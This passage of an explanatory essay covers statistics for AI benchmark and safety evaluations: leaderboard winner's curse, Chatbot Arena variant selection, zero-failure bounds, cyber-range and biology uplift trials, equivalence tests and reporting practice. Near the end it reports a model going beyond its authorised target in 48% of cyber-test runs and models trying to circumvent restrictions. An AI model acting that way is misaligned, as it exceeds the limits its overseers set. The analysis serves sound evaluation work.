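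| SWE-bench Multilingual (programming) | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 points | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 points | 5 |
| LiveBench (instruction following) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks had the largest corrections.

The last column comes from the same resamples. Xu and colleagues record how often each model takes each rank and give every model a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the resamples. Going down the leaderboard, they add models to a tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. In the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first place. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. The leading tier held 13 of the 173 entries.

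The size of this tier depends on the analysis. With 99% intervals it grows to 29 entries. When Xu and colleagues resampled by software project, to allow for similar tasks within a project, it shrank to four. That result is uncertain because there are only 12 projects, and Qiu found that resampling whole projects works badly when there are few of them. The correction to the top score was more stable, at 1.12 points with ordinary resampling and 1.16 by project. (The 0.90 in the table is lower because it averages the corrections for first and second place, which the tied leaders share.)

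The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the estimated inflation. This rule is rough because the old record was also a highest score and probably inflated too, so a small increase over it could be real. The paired difference between the new and old record holders is a better test, but it leads to a similar conclusion here. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and a net gain of four tasks can never be significant under the exact test.

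Larger benchmarks would reduce the inflation in the highest score, but slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to half a point, if the models and the type of task stayed the same.

### Whether the correction works on small tests

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, 200 times. They used one half to rank the models and calculate the correction, and the other half to score the winner again. Before correction, the winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by 2.38 points on average across the 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced this difference to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points.

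The results were worse for the two benchmarks with 50 tasks, where each half had only 25. On the LiveBench test, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high and the correction removed 4.6, leaving it 3.2 points too high. On Tau2 Airline, the score was 4.4 points too high and the correction removed 5.9, so it overshot by about 1.6 points (standard error 0.9).

Arawjo's warning against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions applies only in part to this correction. The warning was about coverage, which for a percentile interval depends on getting the extremes of the resampled scores right. The correction needs only an average, which is easier to estimate. But both methods fail on perfect scores. If all the candidates answer every question correctly, the correction is zero, even though their scores can't be too low and are probably too high.

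Small tests also fit the theory poorly, because it requires resamples that are a small fraction of the test. With 50 tasks, m is 33, or two thirds of them. The choice of m can then change the correction a lot, as it does for Tau2 Airline, where the correction rises from 3.1 to 6.1 points if the exponent that sets m is 0.4 instead of 0.9. For the LiveBench test, it hardly changes. The simulations in which Xu and colleagues knew the true accuracies used between 472 and 2,000 tasks, so they don't show how accurate the correction is at 50. On a test that small, a tester can use the correction as a warning about the likely size of the bias, but shouldn't report the corrected score to a tenth of a point.

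### Choosing a variant before publication

Developers often pick the highest-scoring checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) or prompt before anyone else sees a score. If a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints, or ten equally good prompts, on 50 questions, the best score will be about 7.5 points too high, as in the table for equally good models.

The effect can occur even with a single model if the developer reruns it with different random seeds and reports the best run. In the invented test with 50 questions, one run had a standard error of 4.5 points for the fixed set of questions. The best of ten runs would score 6.9 points too high on average.

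Variants usually differ somewhat in quality, so the best score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose ten variants have true accuracies that vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck specific to each variant adds an error with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4.9²) = 5.7 points, and the best of the ten is on average 1.54 times that, or 8.8 points, above 60%. On average, only 3²/(3² + 4.9²), or 27%, of this lead comes from higher true accuracy. Selection is still worthwhile because the chosen variant is about 2.4 points better than average, but its score overstates its accuracy by about 6.4 points.

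### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only the score of the one they chose. The researchers asked anonymous models who had trained them, and identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

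To see how much a second attempt could raise a score, researchers submitted one Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each plus or minus about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of the two copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the higher of two such scores is about 6 points too high on average.

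The two sides disagree more about the effect of testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena simulated 50 identical submissions with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of only about 11 points. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical models, where any gain is luck. With evenly matched opponents, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high, and somewhat less if some votes are ties.

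In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation by Singh and colleagues mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that its result depends entirely on how much the simulated scores vary. The objection is fair, because part of the best variant's lead in the ten-variant example was real, and finding a better variant does not inflate a score. The 50 to 100 points are therefore not an estimate of the winner's curse on Chatbot Arena.

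LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as users cast new votes after a model's release. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. A score based only on those votes would not have this bias, but if 3,000 old votes stayed in the calculation, the 2,000 new ones would reduce an 11-point bias only to 6.6 points.

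Collecting new votes can't correct for a variant designed to please the leaderboard's voters. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had used a Llama 4 chatbot optimized for the benchmark, and the unoptimized version scored much worse. Those voters probably did prefer the optimized version, but Meta released a different model.

### Fresh questions, resampling or shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. The new score is unbiased no matter how many candidates there were or how the developer chose among them. It is still as noisy as any other score on the same number of questions, and it is no longer unbiased if the developer chooses again after seeing it.

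When there are no new questions, a tester has to correct the original score. Xu and colleagues compared several ways to do this on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 472 tasks. Their version of sample splitting repeatedly splits the existing questions into halves, measures how far the winner's score falls from one half to the other, and scales the average fall to the full test. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, which includes bias and noise.

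| Correction | Bias left in the top score | Typical error of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Resampling fewer tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |
| Empirical Bayes shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |

Resampling had the smallest typical error, although sample splitting left less bias. The methods' typical errors differ little because most of the remaining error is ordinary noise, which none of these methods can remove.

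Shrinkage did badly in this comparison, even though there is a strong theoretical argument for it. A posterior is already based on all the observed scores, which determine the winner, so learning which model won doesn't change it. If the prior is correct, the winner's posterior mean is right on average and needs no further correction for selection.

The best of the ten variants scores 68.8% on average. With the correct prior, centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, shrinkage keeps 27% of that score's lead over 60%. This gives 62.4%, which matches the average true accuracy of the winners. With 100 variants, the best score averages 74.4% and the same rule gives 63.9%, which again matches the winners' average true accuracy. The tester doesn't need to know how many variants there were, provided that their errors are independent and the prior describes all of them.

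The number of variants matters again when the prior is wrong. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points but the tester assumes 6, shrinkage keeps 60% of the lead. The estimate is then 2.9 points too high for the best of ten variants and 4.7 points too high for the best of 100. This partly supports Mayo's complaint that Bayesian methods can ignore how a result came about, because someone who tests enough variants can get an inflated estimate from any prior that shrinks the lead too little.

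A poor prior probably also explains the result in the simulation. The empirical Bayes method fitted one beta distribution to all 173 models. That distribution was so broad that most differences looked real, even those among the closely matched leaders, so the method lowered the top score by only 0.32 points. A prior fitted to the leading group might have done better, but choosing that group by its scores would introduce another selection effect.

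Resampling requires every candidate's result on every question, but it doesn't require a prior. Developers have these results for their own variants. An outsider who sees only the published winner can't resample the discarded variants or use their scores to estimate a prior. They have to rely on new questions or a prior from another source.

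## Small samples in safety tests

Unlike the running example, safety tests usually aren't meant to estimate how much better a new model is on average. Some count rare failures, such as a model giving instructions for making a weapon, so that the developer can estimate how often these would happen in public use. Others check for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network, where even a low success rate matters. Both kinds of test often produce very small counts, including zero.

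### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is θ, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = −3.0. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n

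This is the rule of three. For 100 clean runs the bound is about 3% (2.95% without the approximation), so the model could still fail as often as once in 34 requests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, provided there are more than 30 patients. The bound is one-sided and allots the whole 5% error probability to the upper side, so it is lower than the 3.6% upper limit of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

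| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | almost none | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | almost none | 5% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this calculation for eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Most are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%, which would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million such requests. To predict failures over more queries than a test contains, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, which can be tiny. They then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number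 of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

The rule of three assumes independent runs. If 520 prompts come from 52 templates and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Testers can't estimate this correlation from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same, so they have to estimate it from other data.

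Testers also need to be clear about whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response is 0.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful, so the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown.

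Even a tight bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match real attacks.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The team's success rates in this example are invented, and Kaur points out that a team can estimate its own only by attacking models already known to be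 safe or unsafe. A hundred prompts that an expert adapts one after another count as a single attempt, so the rule of three does not apply to them.

### From three failures to none

Suppose the old model fails in three of 100 runs and the updated model in none. A developer might announce that the update has eliminated the failures. Fisher's exact test takes the total of three failures as given and asks how they would fall between the two models if both had the same failure rate. The probability that all three would belong to the old model is

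(100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) = 0.123

The opposite split would be equally extreme, so the p-value is 0.25. If the developer had sent both models the same 100 prompts, the exact paired test would give the same p-value, because all three discordant prompts would favour the new model. With 100 runs per model and no failures from the new one, the difference could be significant only if the old model failed at least six times.

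Kaur calculates that a two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have 80% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If both models are given the same prompts and their results are compared prompt by prompt, about 1,560 prompts are enough in the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed.

Whether one failure is bad news depends on how many the tester expected. Kaur argues that when failures are fairly common, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, a clean result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times, so both results in Kaur's comparison are reassuring. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, but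 only by 1.5 to 1, and a clean result favours the lower rate by 1.3 to 1.

### Network attacks in ten attempts

Tests of dangerous capabilities can be even smaller, because each attempt is long and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in six of ten.

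| Checkpoint | Completed attacks | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The success rate appears to have doubled, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes, against the first checkpoint's three, for the difference to be significant. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 40 attempts per checkpoint, by the normal approximation. AISI says that the newer checkpoint gave stronger results overall, but these two counts alone don't establish that.

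The number of steps completed is more informative than success or failure. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. AISI's charts shade the range from the worst run to the best. Unlike a confidence interval, which usually narrows with more attempts, this range can only stay the same or widen.

A single genuine success shows that a model has a capability, even if the sample is too small to show that it outperforms other models. A model can hardly guess its way through a 32-step attack as it could a multiple-choice question. After the first three successes, AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Even if each earlier model had failed all ten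 attempts there, comparing three successes with none would give a p-value of 0.21, but the three successes still prove that this model can complete the attack.

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. At an 11% success rate, the lower limit for the first checkpoint, 20 attempts give about a 90% chance. Retrying may be harder in practice, because AISI's range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

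Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. Zero successes in ten attempts leaves an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, and the model might have succeeded with a different setup. AISI was cautious about the first checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, because the model got stuck on ordinary IT sections before reaching the industrial ones. In a paper on the two ranges, AISI also found that raising the computation limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%.

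### Novices in a biology laboratory

Some safety tests measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves what people can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

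The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided test for improvement gave a p-value of 0.759.

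The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

Other results pointed toward a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, the cell culture gap was statistically significant (p = 0.025). That result deserves less weight, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and left out people who had dropped out after random assignment.

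After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all the tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For the core sequence, partial pooling with the other results raised the estimated ratio from 0.79 to 1.32. The evidence that access helped with the core sequence therefore comes largely from progress on the individual tasks, not from the nine people who finished it.

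Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is less convincing than a planned analysis. But it uses far more of the data, and it shows that the trial can't rule out a doubling of the success rate. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because people may get better at using these models and later models may be more helpful.

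### Equivalence and non-inferiority

A headline might wrongly conclude from this trial's non-significant result that AI gives novices no uplift. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes this kind of mistake as forgetting that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". If a non-significant result proved there was no difference, the easiest way to prove a model safe would be to run a very small test.

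Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. Of these, 67% based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference, and only 23% used an appropriate test with a margin set in advance.

In an equivalence test, the tester starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a negligible margin Δ, chosen in advance, and tries to reject that assumption. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. The tester tries to reject a difference of −Δ or below with one test and a difference of +Δ or above with the other. If both differences are rejected at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ, the tester can claim equivalence within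 the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

A non-inferiority test uses only one of those limits. To show that an update hasn't made a model more dangerous, a developer needs the upper limit for the change in the model's failure rate to be below the margin, and a large improvement doesn't count against the claim.

A developer can sometimes show that a failure rate didn't rise by more than a set margin, even when the data can't show that it fell. For the fall from three failures in 100 to none, a 90% interval for the change, calculated from the Wilson limits of the two rates, runs from about −7.3 to 0.2 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the developer can't claim that the failure rate fell. But if the developer set a margin of one point beforehand, the same data support the claim that the rate didn't rise by more than that.

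In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper limit of the 90% interval for the risk ratio is about 2.2. If the margin is a doubling of the success rate, the trial fails to show that uplift is below the margin. The upper limit for the difference in success rates is about 5 percentage points, so the trial would pass with a margin of 10 points. That margin would be far too large, since it would allow the success rate to rise from 6.6% to 16.6%. For rare outcomes, the margin should reflect how much additional harm would be acceptable.

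Claims of equivalence without a margin are also common in AI. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory and computation, performed as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. For a paired test with 80% power, when the true difference is zero and the models disagree on a share d of the questions, Singh gives

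questions needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / Δ²

The median disagreement in Singh's data is 12%, and at that rate, establishing equivalence within two points requires 1,855 questions. In the running example, the models disagreed on 24% of questions, so 50 questions could reliably establish equivalence only within about 17 points. Any real difference between the models raises the number of questions needed.

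### A prior that hides an alarm

A small failure count is noisy, so shrinking it toward earlier results may seem sensible. Suppose a developer ran previous versions of a model 1,000 times and saw one failure. The new version then fails in three of 50 runs, a rate of 6%. If the developer gives the old runs full weight, the estimate is

(1 + 3) / (1,000 + 50) = 0.4%

The 95% credible interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.8%. If the developer had planned to investigate any failure rate above 1%, this analysis would cancel the alarm. With the same prior rate of 0.1% but the weight of only ten runs, the estimate is

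(0.01 + 3) / (10 + 50) = 5.0%

The prior worth 1,000 runs treats those runs as if they came from the new model. But an update may have broken a safeguard, which would make earlier clean runs poor evidence about the current version. The data conflict with this prior, under which the chance of three or more failures in 50 runs was only about 1 in 10,000.

Reducing the weight to ten runs is a crude solution, because it discards most of the old evidence even when nothing has changed. A mixture, like the heavy-tailed prior for breakthroughs, covers both change and no change. Suppose the developer keeps the prior worth 1,000 runs but allows a 1% chance that the update has broken the safeguard. If it has, the failure rate has a broad prior with a mean of 10%, worth ten runs. Three failures raise the probability of a broken safeguard from 1% to 91%, and the estimate becomes 6.1%. A test with no failures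 would leave the low estimate almost unchanged.

When a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on which neutral prior the tester picks. After 100 clean runs, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 1.0%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success, and it gives 0.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses such conflicts to argue that analysts should put their real knowledge into the prior. In a safety test, that knowledge could include how similar models failed and how the developer changed the new one.

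### Decisions near a threshold

Developers' safety policies often require new precautions when a model reaches a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a benchmark where answering 25% of questions correctly would signal a dangerous capability. A score of 75% would clearly be concerning, but few people would consider a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend comparing the threshold with the whole posterior distribution instead of a single score.

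On a 50-question test with a 25% threshold, 12 correct answers (24%) fall below the threshold and 13 (26%) fall above it. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true accuracy is above 25% is 48% for 12 correct answers and 61% for 13. The extra answer reverses a decision based on the score, although it hardly changes the evidence. Any result from 8 to 17 correct answers leaves more than a 5% chance that the true accuracy is on the other side of the threshold.

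What to do with such a probability depends on the cost of each error. Releasing a dangerous model could cause serious harm, while holding back a safe one costs time and money. Let L be the cost of the first error divided by the cost of the second. Kaur's decision rule, which minimises the expected cost, is to release the model only if

probability of danger ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

| Cost of a missed danger relative to a needless delay | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Highest passing score, 50 questions | Highest passing score, 500 questions |
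|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 24% | 24.8% |
| 10 times | 9% | 16% | 22.2% |
| 100 times | 1% | 10% | 20.4% |

A safety test might count a model as dangerous if its true accuracy is above 25%, and treat a missed danger as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With a uniform prior, a model could then pass a 50-question test only if it scored 10% or less, but it could pass a 500-question test with a score of 20%. A developer who believes that a model is safe therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

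The same rule determines how many runs a test for rare failures needs. Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, both are equally likely beforehand, and releasing a model with the higher rate is 100 times as bad as a delay. Kaur finds that the developer needs 915 runs without a failure before releasing the model. If both rates are ten times lower, the developer needs 9,204.

The rule still treats accuracies of 24.9% and 25.1% as completely different, which was the original objection to the threshold. A more realistic calculation would increase the loss gradually with the model's true accuracy. That requires more judgement, but it avoids a sudden change in policy over a negligible difference in capability.

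### The case against always assuming the worst

A simpler policy, which needs no prior, would be to treat every model as if its failure rate were at the 95% upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and warns that such seemingly cautious bounds can backfire when someone uses them in further calculations.

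*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism accumulates when upper bounds are combined. Suppose harm occurs only if three independent safeguards all fail, and none has failed in 100 trials of its own. Multiplying the 95% upper bounds on their failure rates gives a risk of about 26 in a million, while the expected risk with uniform priors is about 1 in a million. The first figure is far more pessimistic than a 95% upper bound on the combined risk would be.

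Upper bounds can also distort comparisons. If one model has no failures in 100 runs and another has seven in 500, their upper bounds are 3.0% and about 2.6%. A developer who chooses by upper bound would pick the second model, mainly because it has been tested more. Under a uniform prior, the posterior mean failure rates are 1.0% and 1.6%, which favour the first model. With so little data on the first model, it may be best to test it further before choosing.

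Caution belongs in L, the loss assigned to a missed danger. If a developer uses a pessimistic failure rate and also demands a very low probability of danger, they count the same concern twice, and nobody can tell how cautious the final decision is. A posterior without added pessimism can still lead to a strict decision if L is high, and others can dispute the probability and the loss separately.

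Upper bounds remain useful for checking a developer's claims. An outsider can calculate 3/n without accepting the developer's prior. If a company reports no failures in 100 runs and says its model fails less than once in 1,000 requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%, so the test alone doesn't support the claim.

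## What developers should report

Readers can check a reported gain only if they know how many questions the test had, how many times each model ran, which questions each model got right and how many versions the developer tried. Announcements of new models usually give little more than percentages.

### What release pages leave out

According to an earlier review that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo writes that 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical tests. These claims differ, because a paper can report standard errors without running a test. If the second is right, the share of papers that report some measure of uncertainty could be higher than 16%.

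OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for its September 2026 flagship, has 40 rows of benchmark scores, in tables without intervals, question counts or run counts. Each score is the highest across the effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. If two settings are equally good, picking the higher of their scores on a 50-question test inflates the result by about 2.8 points on average.

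An outsider can sometimes reconstruct the counts. On FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which match 40 and 36 of the 41 private problems. If Fable also missed the one problem Astra missed, then Astra alone solved four problems and Fable alone solved none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125. Otherwise the counts are five and one, and the p-value is 0.22. Astra's lead of almost ten points is not significant in either case, but readers can't tell that from the percentages alone.

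Counts matter even more for safety results. In a cybersecurity test with impossible or very difficult tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A drop that large would be convincing even with 20 runs per model. But Astra's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8% if it had 50 runs, or 0.1% if it had 3,000, and the release page doesn't give the number of runs. On another internal test, the rate at which models tried to circumvent restrictions fell from 0.29% to 0.00%. Those rates could come from one failure in 345 runs against none, which could easily be due to chance, or from ten in 3,450 against none, which gives a p-value of 0.002.

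Anthropic gives some of this information. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one score as slightly below the earlier model's but "within error bars". For the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic generally averaged scores over five trials and took competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology site. The number of trials is useful, but readers can't calculate a paired difference from two published averages.

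Relative gains are even harder to interpret. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 in an internal test. The counts could be 54 against 49 or 540 against 490. With the smaller counts, the gain could not be significant under the exact paired test, even if the newer model found everything the older one did.

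Google's practice seems to vary. Its DeepMind laboratory gave standard errors for a mathematics system, according to Arawjo's blog post. When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that it beat Opus 5.5 by 59 to 58 on an index that combines nine evaluations. If both scores are rounded, the lead could be from almost zero to almost two points, before allowing for sampling error.

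Sometimes the compared scores don't cover the same tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a 5.5-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. The exclusion alone probably doesn't explain the lead, since Astra would have had to average about 75 points more on those nine tasks than on the rest. OpenAI could check this by comparing the models on the 113 shared tasks.

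Even when developers draw error bars, readers may not know what the bars mean. Arawjo cites an Anthropic chart whose label mentions bootstrap sampling within problems but doesn't specify whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. Resampling within problems would also leave out question noise. Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, labels its margins only as a "range". The only report Arawjo found that used 95% intervals as error bars was METR's page on time horizons, where the bars were almost too faint to see.

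### What the guidance recommends

Miller's 2024 paper recommends a standard error for every score, clustered where questions are related, and a paired analysis for every comparison. It also recommends a power calculation and ways to reduce run noise. Anthropic reports in its summary of the paper that frontier models' results on popular tests correlate at between 0.3 and 0.7, so pairing usually removes a substantial part of the variance. For multiple-choice tests without step-by-step reasoning, developers can often eliminate run noise by using the model's probability for the correct option as the score.

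The US government's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. Its recommendations include quantifying uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question alongside the averages, which would let outsiders calculate paired differences.

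The companion report AI 800-3 focuses on statistical analysis. Keller and colleagues argue that no single formula suits every evaluation. Evaluators should therefore, in their view, state whether they are estimating accuracy on the fixed set of questions or on similar new ones, and disclose the assumptions behind their method.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has also proposed guidelines. According to Arawjo, the Canadian and NIST documents call for 95% confidence intervals and for steps to reduce errors by AI graders, but don't recommend methods for small tests. Arawjo's evalstats package supplies such methods, choosing an interval and a test automatically from the type and amount of data, which is convenient for a small team. But the software can't determine which claim the developer wants to make, so the developer still has to state it, as Keller and colleagues advise.

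Repeated runs are also disputed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They argue that accuracy alone doesn't show how a model fails. If a model always fails the same 30% of tasks, people can fix it or avoid using it for those tasks, but if it fails each task 30% of the time, it can fail on any of them.

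Both positions are reasonable for different claims. If a developer claims higher accuracy on new questions, reruns soon stop helping and the money is often better spent on more questions. One run per task provides almost no evidence that an agent works reliably, however many tasks there are, so a developer who claims reliability should report the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in every run. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 62.5% of the questions in one spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts.

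### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Miller asks for standard errors, and Anthropic notes that readers can multiply them by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. Arawjo wants developers to draw the 95% interval instead. An error bar of one standard error in each direction contains the true value about 68% of the time, but viewers tend to assume the true value is almost certainly inside it.

The choice greatly affects what a chart seems to show. Suppose two models have equal standard errors and their error bars just touch:

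| Type of error bar | p-value if results are unrelated | p-value if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each way | 0.16 | 0.046 |
| 95% interval | 0.006 | 0.00009 |

Bars of one standard error can fail to overlap even when the evidence of a difference is weak. Overlap is a poor guide with 95% intervals too, so a developer who wants to show that one model is better should plot the paired difference with its own interval. Arawjo also suggests shading that fades beyond the 95% limits, because viewers otherwise treat the end of the bar as a sharp boundary.

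The dispute is narrow, since Arawjo also wants standard errors reported, just not drawn as error bars. On a small test, however, the 95% interval is better in text too, because readers can't calculate it from the standard error of a perfect score, which is zero. Developers can avoid most of the problem by publishing the number of correct answers and the number of questions. If the answers are independent and marked right or wrong, anyone can calculate either measure from those two numbers.

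### A report for the running example

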